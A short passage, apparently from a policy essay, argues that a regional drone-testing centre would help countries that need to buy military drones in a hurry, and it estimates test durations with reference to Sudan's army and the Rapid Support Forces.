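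The centre would help these countries most if they ever had to buy in a hurry, because it would already have results for the drones on sale. An army at war is unlikely to send its drones abroad for months of trials. At 100 flights a day, 300 flights in each of the 72 conditions would take 216 days, but testing only the most important condition would take three. Sudan's army could spare a few drones for that long if its supplier paid. The Rapid Support Forces, which no regional centre would be likely to admit as a member, would keep flying its drones untested.
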